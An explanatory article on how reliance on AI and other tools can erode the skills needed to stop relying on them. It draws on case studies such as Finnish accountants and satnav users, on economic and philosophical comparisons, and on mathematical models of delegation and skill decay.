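# Reliance on AI that weakens the ability to stop relying on it

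## What it means for reliance to weaken the ability to stop

Reliance on a tool is self-entrenching when it weakens what the user would need in order to stop, making further reliance more likely. The tool may be a chatbot, a diagnostic program or something much older and simpler. Many useful things are hard to give up, but self-entrenching reliance gets harder to give up the longer it lasts, even if the tool doesn't change.

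In a hypothetical case, a driver who knows her city well buys a satellite navigation unit for one awkward journey, then leaves it on because it warns of roadworks. She follows its spoken directions for eight years. The city changes a little in that time, but her memory of it fades much more. When the unit stops working one evening on the far side of town, she cannot get home without stopping to ask for directions, and the next day she buys a spare unit.

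She could instead have spent a few weekends driving without directions until she knew the streets again. Eight years earlier she would not have needed the practice. Still, none of her decisions along the way has been foolish. She has to be at work on Monday, the directions are good, and a spare is cheap.

Reliance is what the driver does when she lets the tool pick the route and acts on the result. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) treats trust as an attitude that affects reliance. The two are distinct, because a driver can distrust the directions and still follow them. Her fallback is whatever she would turn to if the tool were gone, in this case her memory of the streets. For someone who confides in a chatbot, it might be a sister. Unaided performance is how well she does the task without the tool. Exit cost is what she would lose by stopping, including the time and effort of rebuilding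 the fallback.

Some of the drawbacks of quitting have nothing to do with her skill. Navigation systems also flag speed cameras and reroute around traffic, as Auto Trader, a British car marketplace, points out, and she would have lost those features whenever she quit. The other drawbacks have grown over the years of use because she has lost practice at finding her own way. She need not crave the directions as an addict would, and her lost practice also sets her case apart from the usual difficulty of switching suppliers.

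It is hard to tell from the outside how difficult it would be for someone to stop relying on AI. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, imagines two AI users who behave identically today. One adopted AI last week and can still draw on years of independent practice, while the other has relied on it for so long that their expertise is gone.

### A worked example

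Suppose a person scores 70 out of 100 on a task alone and 80 with a tool. Stopping on the first day would lower their score by 10 points. After a year of steady use, they still score 80 with the tool but only 55 alone, so stopping would now lower their score by 25 points. The extra 15 points come entirely from the decline in the person's own ability, since the tool has not improved.

The tool seems more helpful as the person becomes less able to work without it. They might accurately say that it helps by 10 points on the first day and by 25 points a year later. Using the second answer to measure the tool's quality would credit the tool for the user's lost ability.

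The 25 points measure only the immediate drop from stopping. If the lost ability returns at a steady 2.5 points a month, the person would need six months without the tool to get back to 70. If their employer accepts no work below 65, their work would be unacceptable for the first four of those months. A year earlier, the same person could have stopped using the tool and still scored 70, which the employer would have accepted.

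On these invented numbers, the year with the tool was still worthwhile. The person gained 10 points over working alone in each of twelve months, or 120 in total. The erosion then takes away an average of 7.5 points a month over six months of recovery, or 45 in total. But the year also made it harder to stop using the tool, so whether reliance is worthwhile and whether it entrenches itself are separate questions.

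The example assumes that the assisted score stays at 80 while the user's unassisted skill falls. Lambiotte's model makes the same simplification, which will often be wrong. If the user's own knowledge helps to catch the tool's mistakes, losing some of it might lower the assisted score to 75. The gap would then be 20 points instead of 25, which looks like an improvement even though the person does worse than before both with the tool and without it. The size of the gap therefore means little without the two scores.

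### The four conditions

Reliance entrenches itself when four things hold together:

1. Use weakens the fallback.
2. Stopping depends on that fallback.
3. A weaker fallback leads to more use.
4. Recovery is slower or costlier than the user will bear.

If any of them fails, so does the pattern, and each of them can fail.

Using a tool does not always weaken the ability to do without it. Chalkidis and Søgaard give the example of the pocket calculator, which has little or no ill effect on adults who already know their arithmetic. Much depends on how much people still practise the skill without the tool. TaxiPoint's *LOCAL KNOWLEDGE WINS* reports a survey of 1,601 British drivers by the motoring organisation RAC, in which only 8% used satellite navigation on every journey and 89% of users sometimes ignored its directions. The driver with the spare unit is at the most reliant end of that range.

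A case from accounting comes closer to hers. For more than ten years, a Finnish IT services firm used software that calculated the depreciation of fixed assets and filled in the tax reports. In 2015 the firm decided to replace it with a system that left most of this work to the accountants. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, found that the accountants repeatedly did not know how to calculate and report depreciations that the old software had handled. The finding rests mainly on three employees who had worked with both systems, and nobody had tested their skills beforehand, but few studies have looked at what happens after such a tool is removed.

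People may lose a skill and still be able to stop relying on AI. In a fuller account of the same firm, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) see no problem when a technology has made a skill truly obsolete, as typing has done to cursive writing. They see a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand well enough to step in. A person who has lost a skill may also be able to turn to a colleague who kept it or a paper procedure that still works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how whole organisations can keep the legal authority and the physical means to switch off an AI system but still find it very hard to do so because they have no workable alternative. It proposes independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed transitions, all of which give the organisation a way to carry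 on when the system stops.

When reliance on AI weakens people's ability to work without it, the loss becomes self-reinforcing only if it leads them to use AI more, which is easy to take for granted. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults understand AI dependence, one participant describes being "not able to initiate projects without brainstorming with AI" and using it habitually. Someone caught in this loop would feel that way, but someone who had always found it hard to start projects and now had help might say the same thing, so the remark can't settle whether the difficulty or the AI use came first.

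People who notice a decline may instead practise more. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. A physician with that worry might turn the software off one day a week, and the loop would then correct itself, but she has to notice the decline first. The Finnish accountants saw no danger while their software ran, and realised what they had forgotten only after it was gone. Where the pull towards more use is strong enough, mathematical models produce bistability, meaning two outcomes are stable under the same conditions. The starting point determines which one a population reaches.

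The pessimistic case needs the most care on whether people can recover lost abilities. People relearn things faster than they first learned them, a finding that goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory research in the nineteenth century. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), a theoretical paper that argues for a "re-entry barrier" after long delegation to AI, accepts this and predicts that lost abilities will return at the normal rate with deliberate retraining. It argues that people struggle to begin retraining because they have less confidence in their own judgement and less patience with uncertainty. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) classes ordinary dependence on technology as usually reversible through an intentional change of behaviour. Whether people make that change depends on how hard the first weeks are.

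The accountants recovered. They studied the regulations, copied the old software's report forms into spreadsheets, wrote manuals for one another and took courses. For the hardest cases, the firm bought advice from the old software's vendor. One accountant, who had mostly done general accounting, now spent most of her time on fixed assets and disliked the change. Management had removed the software without the team asking for it, and the accountants resented the decision. The case shows that people can rebuild a fallback after ten years, but it gives little reason to think these accountants would have chosen to.

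Most studies of AI use address one or two of these conditions, and the strength of their evidence depends on which ones. Measuring people's unaided performance before and after a period of AI use tests whether use weakens the fallback, but not whether those people will now use AI more or how fast they would recover. Usage that rises month after month could equally result from the loop or from a product that keeps improving. Testing recovery requires taking the tool away and measuring performance for long enough to see whether the skill returns.

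### Skills lost, skills never gained, and other people

The driver and the older accountants lost skills they once had. The driver's son, who learned to drive with the directions already on, never learned to find his way across the city. *AI In Dental Education* (Quinn, 2026) describes this distinction, which Ke and colleagues drew for medicine in *Nature Medicine*. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse, while never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work from the start. Ke and colleagues add mis-skilling, in which a person learns the tool's errors as if they were correct. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine*, a review of the medical literature, calls lost opportunities to learn "upskilling inhibition".

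In one Finnish office, an accountant who had managed fixed assets by hand before the software arrived had forgotten how. Another accountant there had never done the work without the software and so, as Rinta-Kahila et al. observe, had no manual skill to lose.

Never-skilling weakens the fallback only by comparison with what the person would have learned without the tool. Suppose a beginner scores 30 alone and would reach 70 after a year of ordinary practice. With the tool, the beginner scores 80 from the first week, practises little, and ends the year at 35 alone. Unaided performance has risen by 5 points, and the gap between working with the tool and working without it has shrunk from 50 points to 45. With ordinary practice, the gap would have been 10. A before-and-after study of one group will miss this loss, so a researcher needs a second group that learned without the tool. Good work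 done with the tool can also hide the problem, because performance with assistance is an unreliable guide to what a person has learned, as Greengrass (2026) argues for clinicians in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*.

Recovery also differs. The older accountant could count on relearning the work faster than she had first learned it, while her colleague had to learn it for the first time with clients waiting.

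Some fallbacks are relationships rather than skills. Someone who talks to a chatbot about a bad week instead of ringing a friend may lose no ability but have fewer people to ring a year later. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) names emotional over-dependence on AI as a critical concern alongside the loss of skills. The four conditions apply to both, but recovery works differently. A driver can relearn the streets whenever she likes, while repairing a friendship also depends on the friend, who may have moved away or made other friends. How well a person copes without the chatbot also can't be scored out of 100, so unaided performance has to be replaced by rougher signs, such as how often someone sees other people and whom they would call in trouble.

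### Where the question arises

Four areas of use show different aspects of the problem. In emotional support, the fallback is other people. In learning, it is knowledge the student has yet to form, so the main worry is never-skilling. Of the four, navigation is the area where ordinary people have been handing a mental skill to machines the longest. In AI oversight, people check a system's work and are supposed to stop it when it goes wrong. The fallback also helps them do this, because the knowledge a supervisor would need to do the task alone is often the same knowledge needed to spot the system's mistakes.

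Use is already widespread. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite estimates that more than a billion people use generative AI. They also cite a 2025 ranking of its uses that put therapy and companionship first, though the ranking drew mainly on anonymous Reddit posts and so does not represent the general public. In a report on ChatGPT that they cite, practical guidance, writing and information-seeking, the uses closest to study, made up nearly 78% of the total. In the RAC survey, 91% of drivers used satellite navigation at least occasionally. People who oversee AI are harder to count because they usually do so as part of another job, like the accountants who were legally responsible for figures their software had calculated.

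## How this harm differs from over-trust, addiction and ordinary dependence

People who worry about losing skills to AI often worry about addiction too. *Brainrot*, a May 2026 position paper by Chalkidis and Søgaard, argues that AI safety research has neglected both deskilling and addiction and that both result from over-reliance. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to cognition or mental health. Two concerned addiction and none concerned deskilling. A keyword search will miss papers that describe skill loss in other words, and some research on deskilling appears in medical journals. The count is a rough guide to what AI engineers think about, but it doesn't measure how much harm there is.

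Treating the two together may also hide a difference. The driver with the spare navigation unit couldn't get home, even though she had never craved the directions, she had no contract to break, and nobody was coercing her. If one of the older ideas about unhealthy dependence fully explained her case, we wouldn't need a new one.

### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong or when one's own judgement would be better, so a researcher can count it decision by decision. A driver over-relies on her satnav if she follows its instruction to turn into a closed road. Following thousands of correct instructions isn't over-reliance, but her memory of the streets still fades because she doesn't practise finding her own way.

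A more accurate tool can reduce over-reliance without restoring the practice a user has lost. Suppose a user accepts every answer a tool gives. If the tool is wrong 10 times in 100, she over-relies on it 10 times. If a newer version is wrong once in 100, she over-relies on it only once, but she still practises no more than before and has less reason to start.

Chalkidis and Søgaard use "over-reliance" more broadly, to mean delegating tasks in a way that weakens one's own capabilities. This definition already includes the loss of skill, so it is hard to ask whether over-reliance causes that loss.

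Over-reliance and loss of skill reinforce each other. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, point out that AI systems rarely give any sign that they are failing, unlike a damaged shovel or an aircraft with warning lights. A user who has also lost knowledge and confidence is then less likely to reject a bad suggestion. Lost skill can therefore lead to over-reliance, but a new user who has lost no skill can also over-rely on AI from the start.

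### Addiction

Economists can define addiction without any reference to craving. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more of it later. Their model treats past consumption as a stock, *S*, which grows with present consumption *c* and fades at a rate δ:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = c - \delta S$$

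For addiction to be possible, a larger stock has to make the next unit of consumption more valuable. That isn't enough by itself, because a far-sighted person also sees the future cost of adding to the stock, and the cost may climb faster than the appeal. The full condition is

$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS}$$

Here σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, $\alpha_{cS}$ is how much a larger stock adds to the value of one more unit, and $-\alpha_{SS}$ reflects how steeply the future harm grows. People meet the condition more easily if they are impatient or if the effects of past use wear off quickly for them.

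Skill loss meets the necessary part. Take the worker who scores 80 with a tool and 70 alone, and let her unaided score fall by *k* for each unit of past use. If she does a share *c* of her work with the tool, her average score is

$$80c + (70 - kS)(1 - c)$$

Shifting work to the tool therefore gains her 10 + *kS* points, which is 10 on the first day and 25 once *kS* has reached 15. Past use has raised the value of present use, as Becker and Murphy require, so she may well be an addict by their definition. But they also count jogging and religion as beneficial addictions, so we can't conclude much about harm from their definition.

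The same formula shows how she differs from a smoker. In a harmful addiction, Becker and Murphy say, heavy past consumption makes a given amount less satisfying now. The worker loses *k*(1 − *c*) points for each extra unit of past use, and that loss shrinks to zero as *c* approaches 1. If she uses the tool for everything, she therefore gets none of the warning that a smoker gets from declining satisfaction. Her lost skill has no effect until something forces *c* back down, and then she loses all 15 points at once.

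Ending this reliance also differs from ending an addiction. Becker and Murphy conclude that strong addictions end only by going "cold turkey". Abstinence alone would not help the driver, who could stop using the navigation unit, take the bus for a year and learn no streets. An employee whose firm rejects work scoring under 65 would do better to practise without the tool one day a week and use it on the other four than to quit outright. Becker and Murphy include a term in their equations for effort spent reducing the stock built up by past consumption, which could cover retraining, but they drop it when they analyse the dynamics.

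Clinical definitions of addiction are narrower. Aviel Goodman's 1990 definition, which Chalkidis and Søgaard quote, requires repeated failure to control the behaviour and persistence despite significant harm. The driver shows neither. Chalkidis and Søgaard also propose different remedies for skill loss and addiction. To protect skills, they want assistants to question users and make them think. To curb addiction, they want prompts to disengage and enforced time limits. A time limit would leave the driver stranded on the ring road, though it might help a compulsive user of a companion chatbot.

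### Switching costs and domination

Economists also study customers who stay with a supplier because leaving is a nuisance. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, describe how switching costs hold customers to a supplier even after a rival becomes more efficient, and give that supplier market power over them. This closely resembles the harm described here, since in both cases an easy choice becomes hard to undo. But switching costs apply to changing suppliers, and the driver can change to another make of navigation unit in an afternoon. She would struggle to go without any unit, and having more makes to choose from doesn't make that easier.

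Competition also protects the driver less than it protects a customer locked in to one firm. Farrell and Klemperer note that firms compete in advance for customers they expect to lock in, with introductory offers and price wars, so these customers may recover beforehand part of what they will later lose. The driver depends on navigation units in general and could buy her next one from any maker, so no single maker has much reason to compensate her for forgetting the streets.

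In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, the political philosopher Frank Lovett defines domination as dependence on a social relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power. On his account, people are more dependent the more they would lose by leaving. The power doesn't have to be used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the example of a slaveholder who chooses to leave the people he enslaves alone but still dominates them. The idea applies fairly well to AI, since a company that could triple its price or withdraw a model has power over its dependent users even in years when it does neither.

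Lovett and his fellow theorist Philip Pettit hold that only agents can dominate people, so weather and disease can't. No vendor has power over someone who runs an open model on her own computer, but she can lose the same skills as other users. Other philosophers say that people can also be dominated by markets, social structures, or the "algo-bosses" that set workloads and cut paid hours in some warehouses. But they too are describing power over people, and someone running her own model can lose her skills without anyone having power over her.

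Domination also doesn't have to build up over time. A tenant can be at her landlord's mercy from the day she moves in. In this theory, skill loss matters mainly because it makes leaving harder, which can give an ordinary supplier real power over the people who rely on it.

### What a satisfied user gives up

Even if the tool works, nobody is exploiting the user and she is content to keep using it, she has still lost the option to stop. Economists have a way of valuing options that people may never use.

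*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses the decision to develop wilderness. Once developers build on a valley, nobody can restore it, but if they wait, they can still build later, when people know more about what the valley is worth. Waiting therefore has a value that a forecast of average benefits leaves out. The OECD calls this quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn while waiting. Arrow and Fisher's argument holds even for a decision-maker who isn't averse to risk and cares only about average outcomes.

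People can usually regain lost skills, so keeping the option to work without the tool is worth less than it would be if the loss were permanent. How much less depends on the job. Suppose a worker does one day in five without the tool, which keeps her unaided score at 70 but loses her an average of 2 points a month, or 24 over a year. If she then learns that she can't keep the tool, she carries on at 70. A colleague who never practised starts at 55 and takes six months to catch up, losing 45 points in total. On these numbers, practice is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the tool is above 24/45, or about 53%, so most people would rightly skip it.

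If the employer refuses any work below 65, nothing the colleague produces for four months counts. The colleague loses 280 points in that time and another 5 during the last two months of catching up. Practice is then worthwhile at any chance above 24 in 285, or about 8%. A satisfied user has much more to lose when work below a certain standard is useless. Someone who uses AI to write birthday poems has little to fear from this.

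Many people would object to losing an ability even if they were certain never to need it, and option value can't explain that objection. The blogger Scott Alexander isolates it in a fable known as "The Whispering Earring", posted in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (Scott, 2012). The earring gives its wearer advice that is always better than the wearer's own ideas. Its first advice is "Better for you if you take me off," which it never repeats to anyone who ignores it. Its later advice extends from careers to breakfast and eventually to individual muscle movements. Wearers become rich and much loved, but priests preparing the wearers' bodies for burial find that the neocortex has wasted away.

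A book in the story records 274 wearers, none of whom regretted following the earring's advice and all of whom regretted any disobedience. Read literally, this means that everyone who kept the earring on regretted it, because its first piece of advice was to take it off.

The earring in Scott Alexander's story "The Whispering Earring" makes no mistakes, serves only its wearer and never breaks, so objections based on over-reliance, domination and option value don't apply to it. One early commenter saw nothing left to object to, since somebody is living a wonderful life and it doesn't matter who. Alexander asked whether the commenter would swallow a parasitic worm that would eat their brain, absorb their goals and live their life better than they would. A later essay, *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"*, defends the earring on the grounds that anything able to reproduce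 a person's behaviour, memories, goals and values contains a model good enough to be that person. A reader of the LessWrong version replied that the earring makes more effective decisions than the wearer would, and that pursuing the same goals more effectively doesn't make it the wearer.

The fable is a weak warning about AI because its author stipulates that the wearer's brain wastes away. Another commenter complained that this made the earring too easy to refuse, and proposed a pair of glasses with a dial from 0 to 1. Turning up the dial makes a bad career move sound more annoying and salad taste better. The wearer freely chooses every turn of the dial but still becomes dependent. This is much closer to how people take up AI, and it is much harder to say when they should have stopped.

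### Obsolete skills, farmers and extended minds

Theorists of domination worry about "cheap domination", a definition so loose that everyone is always dominated and nobody has grounds for complaint. Self-entrenching reliance could also be defined too loosely, since most successful tools have left people worse at something.

Buijsman and colleagues concede that a coder who loses some ability to write code alone may have no problem if she writes better code with an assistant. They reserve their concern for decision-making and control over one's own values. They seem to draw the line in the wrong place, because a coder responsible for a hospital's payroll may have to find a fault that the assistant introduced, which requires being able to read code. A skill is obsolete when nobody will need it again, even to check the tool. Mental arithmetic is close to obsolete, because calculators are almost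 never wrong and are cheap to replace.

Sam Gilbert, who studies cognition at University College London, doubts that there will be widespread deskilling. He told Pillay (2026), in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, that maps reduced people's incentive to memorise routes but not their capacity to do so. If he is right, lost skills should come back with practice, which makes the fourth condition, slow or costly recovery, less likely to be met. But being able to relearn a skill doesn't help someone who needs it immediately. The driver could still learn streets when her unit died, but she was on the wrong side of town that evening and hadn't learned the ones she needed.

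Another objection is that everyone depends on doctors and farmers, and is better off for it. Reliance on doctors usually fails the first condition, because ten years of seeing a surgeon doesn't make a patient any worse at surgery. Farming is the harder case. Most city dwellers descend from people who could grow food, but would starve if they had to grow their own. That reliance did entrench itself, and it was worth it. It stays safe because the farmers still know how to farm, and there are so many of them that nobody depends on any one. Adam Smith said roughly the same of a tradesman with a thousand customers. Division of labour moves a skill from one person to another, whereas AI could leave a trade in which nobody has it. A town where one accountant in ten still works by hand is in a far better position than a town where none do, even if the rest of its accountants are just as helpless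 without AI.

Some philosophers would reject measuring people without their tools. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if he carries it everywhere and consults it as others consult their memory. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, lists the conditions Clark later set: the resource must be reliably available and easy to consult, and the person must accept what it provides more or less automatically. If a navigation unit meets these conditions, testing the driver without it is like testing her with part of her brain switched off, and a low score shows only that she does worse without that part.

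On this view, losing the tool is worse, because an outage injures the user and a company that can retire a model owns part of its customers' minds. Oliveira adds another test, maintainability, which requires that people remain able to judge whether they should still rely on the tool. Someone with no relevant ability of their own probably could not do that.

Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, are more hopeful. They imagine Saira, a blind woman whose earpiece names the objects in front of her. After a year she no longer notices the device and is simply aware of doors. When a fault stops it from announcing tables, she realises something is wrong because she is in her own kitchen and knows there is a table there. So a person can use a tool without thinking about it and still notice when it fails. But Saira notices because of what she knows without the earpiece,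 and in a stranger's kitchen she would walk into the table. Naeem and Hauser also imagine users of an unreliable early version, many of whom kept their canes as a fallback.

Clark, speaking to Pillay, distinguishes delegating to AI from cooperating with it. He suggests that in the best case, a person's prompts improve the output, which then improves their next prompts. When that happens, using AI strengthens the user and does not entrench their reliance on it.

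Some people understand the trade and want it. A man of seventy who has always hated filling in tax forms may hand them to an AI for good, and it would be paternalistic to stop him. But few people choose so clearly. The Finnish accountants didn't, and most users never decide to give up a skill as such, because they only make decisions about one task at a time. One reader of the earring story proposed a sensible policy of wearing the earring for a day or two a week, and taking it off for a month if it ever gives advice with no plausible rationale. The days without it would give the wearer regular practice at managing alone, but the second rule would work only while the wearer could still tell what was plausible.

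### When access fails or ought to end

If AI is nearly always available, people may rarely need to work without it. Short interruptions are not a great threat. Chalkidis and Søgaard mention that free plans stop responding for several hours once a user reaches a limit, and a user who keeps working during those hours may even stay in practice. Rare, long failures are more dangerous because people will have had years to forget how to work without AI. These failures also affect all of a system's users at once, so colleagues who rely on the same system can't help.

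Users can also keep their access but on worse terms. A supplier may raise its price once customers can't manage without it, using the market power Farrell and Klemperer describe, though rivals will limit this. A developer may also replace a model with one that is better at most tasks but worse at the one a particular user needs. This is only an annoyance for someone who can still do that task alone.

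Near-permanent access to a tool doesn't protect people when the tool is faulty or someone has tampered with it. The tool keeps giving answers, so somebody has to decide to stop using it, and they will compare it with what people can do without it. Suppose a hospital learns that an attacker may have altered its scan-reading software. If its radiologists can still read scans, it turns the software off that morning. If they can't, it has to choose between suspect readings and none, and may well leave the software on. The same problem across a whole society is part of the worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over so many functions to AI that they cannot take them back.

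A fallback is useful even if the tool never goes down, because people who have one can act on bad news about the tool and have less reason to explain it away.

### Whether it is more than a loss of autonomy

Philosophers already describe much of this harm as a loss of autonomy. Buijsman and colleagues define autonomy as self-government, which a person can have to a greater or lesser degree in a particular domain. It requires competence and values that are authentically the person's own. Deskilling reduces competence over time, so they treat it as a loss of autonomy in that domain. Unlike option value, this account explains why the earring is disturbing even though it never fails. The concept of self-entrenchment adds little to their explanation of what is wrong with losing the means to stop.

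An AI system can damage a user's autonomy without becoming harder to stop relying on, for instance by steering the user's values or by failing without warning on the first day of use. It can also become harder to stop relying on with no obvious loss of competence, as when a chatbot takes the place of someone's friends.

Loss of autonomy and reliance that weakens the ability to stop can occur together, but recognizing them depends on different facts. Suppose two coders' scores on work done without AI assistants have both fallen from 70 to 55. The first could return to 70 with a month's practice, and she practices every week because the decline annoyed her. The second would need two years, and she now hands over design decisions as well because she no longer trusts her own. Judged by present competence, both have lost the same amount of autonomy. They differ in how long recovery would take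 and whether the loss is leading to more use. The wrong done to the second coder is familiar, so calling it a "distinct harm" probably claims too much. But it comes about in a distinct way, which a test of accuracy, craving or contract terms would not detect.

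## Mathematical models of skill loss and return

The two coders whose unaided scores had fallen from 70 to 55 would have looked identical on a test that day, although one was on her way back to 70 and the other was handing over more and more of her work. During 2026, several groups of researchers wrote equations to work out what determines whether a person, or a whole profession, recovers or grows more reliant on AI. In most of these equations, the researchers assume that using AI weakens a skill and that people with weaker skills use AI more, then calculate whether anyone regains the skill.

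If practice restores a skill once the person stops using the tool, ordinary forgetting is like a doorbell button, which springs back when released. Skill loss could instead be like a light switch, which is bistable, meaning that it can rest in either of two positions. A push past the middle flips the switch, and it stays flipped after the push ends. This effect is called hysteresis, meaning that a change does not undo itself when the condition that caused it returns to its old value.

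### One person and one AI

Suppose someone faces a steady stream of similar tasks, does some of them alone and gives the rest to an AI. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe such a person with two numbers. One is unaided skill, θ, which runs from 0 to 1. The other is the share of tasks the person delegates, *p*. The AI has a fixed skill of its own, $\theta_a$. The two numbers change over time as follows:

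$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta p\,\theta\big]$$

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\, p(1-p)\big[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\big]$$

In the skill equation, the gain from practice is (1 − *p*)(1 − θ), which is larger when the person does more of the work and has more left to learn. The loss from delegating is Δ*p*θ, where Δ sets how strongly disuse erodes skill compared with how strongly practice builds it. The factor θ(1 − θ) in front keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows all change near either end.

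In the delegation equation, Huang and Vishnoi compare the AI's work with the person's, scoring each by its squared distance from perfect. Delegation rises when the AI does better, which makes the bracket positive, and falls when the person does better. The constant κ sets how quickly the person's habits respond.

If a manager fixes the share of delegated work, only the skill equation matters, and skill settles at

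$$\theta^\infty = \frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p}$$

With 30% of tasks delegated and a decay strength of 2, skill settles at 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54, for beginners and experts alike. If the manager cuts the delegated share to 10%, everyone's skill gradually rises to 0.82. The skill loss is real but reversible, because skill responds to changes in the share in both directions.

The switch appears when people choose how much to delegate. Suppose someone with a skill of 0.5 works with an AI of equal skill and delegates 40% of her tasks. Practice adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and erosion subtracts 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40, so her skill starts to fall. The AI is now slightly better than she is, so she delegates more and practices less, until she delegates everything and has no skill left. If she had started by delegating 30%, practice would have added 0.35 and erosion would have subtracted 0.30. She would have become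 slightly better than the AI, delegated less and eventually mastered the task.

Practice holds her skill at 0.5 when she gives the AI one task in three, and her skill falls when she gives it more. If she and the AI are both at 0.8, the threshold drops to one task in nine, because she has less left to learn from practice and more to lose from disuse.

Someone with a skill of 0.8 would be safer with a weak AI than with a strong one. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, for every starting point, raising the AI's skill never widens the range of habits from which people recover. They also prove that for any starting skill short of perfect and any delegation above zero, some AI is good enough to reduce the person's skill to zero.

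While this happens, the results may look good. A learner with skill 0.4 who delegates some work to an AI at 0.5 immediately produces better work than she would alone. Huang and Vishnoi show that her advantage over an identical learner without AI always ends, no later than when the other learner's skill reaches the AI's. In their equation, the learner without AI takes about 0.74 units of time to climb from 0.4 to 0.5, but 5.1 units to reach 0.8. Delegating to an AI at 0.8 could therefore seem to help for up to seven times as long, and a trial that ended during that period would show only the benefit.

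The end points are too extreme to take literally, since hardly anyone forgets a trade completely. Huang and Vishnoi call the model qualitative and test several less extreme versions. If people also learn something by studying the AI's answers, the low-skill end point rises above zero. When that learning is half as strong as the decay, a person who delegates everything ends up with a third of the AI's skill. Users who overestimate the AI fall into the low-skill state more easily. These versions still have two outcomes, though for some versions Huang and Vishnoi rely on simulations and partial analysis.

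The assumption that the person never looks ahead is harder to accept. She responds only to whether she or the AI has done better recently, without considering that her skills may fade. A student who has seen her older brother struggle in an exam without his chatbot might use her own less, even while it still does better than she does. The equations leave out this kind of foresight, so they describe people who judge a tool by its recent results, which is probably most people most of the time.

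### Tools that hide how they work

A paper map and a satnav both get a driver across town, but the driver can learn the town from the map. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute builds a model around that difference. In Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, each tool has a transparency, τ, which is the share of its workings that a user could reconstruct in her head. Competence without the tool, ι, changes according to

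$$\frac{d\iota}{dt} = r(1-x)(\tau - \iota) - \mu x\,\iota$$

where *x* is the share of steps the user leaves to the tool, *r* is the speed of learning and μ the speed of decay. Practice moves her towards τ, so transparency is a ceiling on what she can know. A second equation raises *x* when the tool is readily available and her competence has slipped below about 0.5, the level at which the temptation to hand over the work grows sharply.

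Krakauer then varies how available the tool is, from 0 to 1. With a fully transparent tool, well-trained users stay competent until availability passes 0.87, and then their competence collapses. Lowering availability to 0.8 or 0.6 doesn't restore it; availability has to fall below about 0.38. At an availability of 0.6, two users of the same tool can settle at competences of 0.99 and 0.19 because their histories differ.

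Someone who starts using the tool before learning any of the skill ends up dependent once availability exceeds about 0.38, compared with 0.87 for someone who learned the skill first. This is a mathematical version of never-skilling, and Krakauer concludes that schools should teach arithmetic before giving students calculators, and programming before giving them coding agents.

His most striking claim is that opaque tools such as satnavs make every user dependent, "however skilled the user". He assigned maps a transparency of 0.93 and satnavs 0.25, without measuring either. The claim follows because a ceiling of 0.25 is well below the 0.5 at which temptation sets in.

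The equation leads to this result for a bad reason, which is that Krakauer assumes all learning comes through the tool. A driver with a competence of 0.9 who owns a satnav but finds every route from memory has an *x* of 0. Her competence therefore changes at a rate of *r*(0.25 − 0.9), which is negative, so practising makes her worse. When Krakauer calculates which users keep their skills, he also starts each of them no higher than the tool's ceiling, so a driver who has known the streets for twenty years would start at 0.25 at most.

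Real drivers can also learn from the streets, and the Finnish accountants drew on much more than their old software when they relearned their work. The limit on how much people can relearn depends on everything they can still learn from, including colleagues and textbooks. The tool's transparency therefore matters most when those other sources are gone. If the last people who understood a process have retired and nobody wrote it down, people may be able to recover only what they can work out from the tool itself.

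### A population of imitators

People rarely decide on their own whether to use AI. They copy colleagues who they see getting more done, which can spread either AI use or working without it. Lambiotte models a population in which each person works either with AI or without it. Work done without AI is worth the person's skill, *s*, which is at most 1, and work done with AI is worth *b*, whoever does it. Skill rises towards 1 in people who work without AI and decays towards 0 in people who use it.

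From time to time, each person looks at someone else chosen at random and may copy that person's way of working. The chance of copying is 50% if the two earn the same and 70% if the other person earns 0.5 more. Lambiotte suggests picturing people who reconsider about once a week and whose skills take about five weeks to adapt.

The model starts with a population of experts who each earn 1. The first person to try AI earns *b*, so AI spreads only if it earns her more than expert work does (*b* > 1).

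He then supposes that everyone uses AI and has lost the skill entirely. One person goes back to working without AI. At first her work is worth nothing, but practice raises her skill to about 0.33 after two weeks and 0.63 after five. She keeps seeing colleagues who get *b* without effort, though, and if payoffs made no difference to her, she would give up after two weeks on average. Over many such attempts, people's skill while working without AI averages 0.29. Those who have regained more skill also last a little longer, which raises the average at the tipping point to 0.32.

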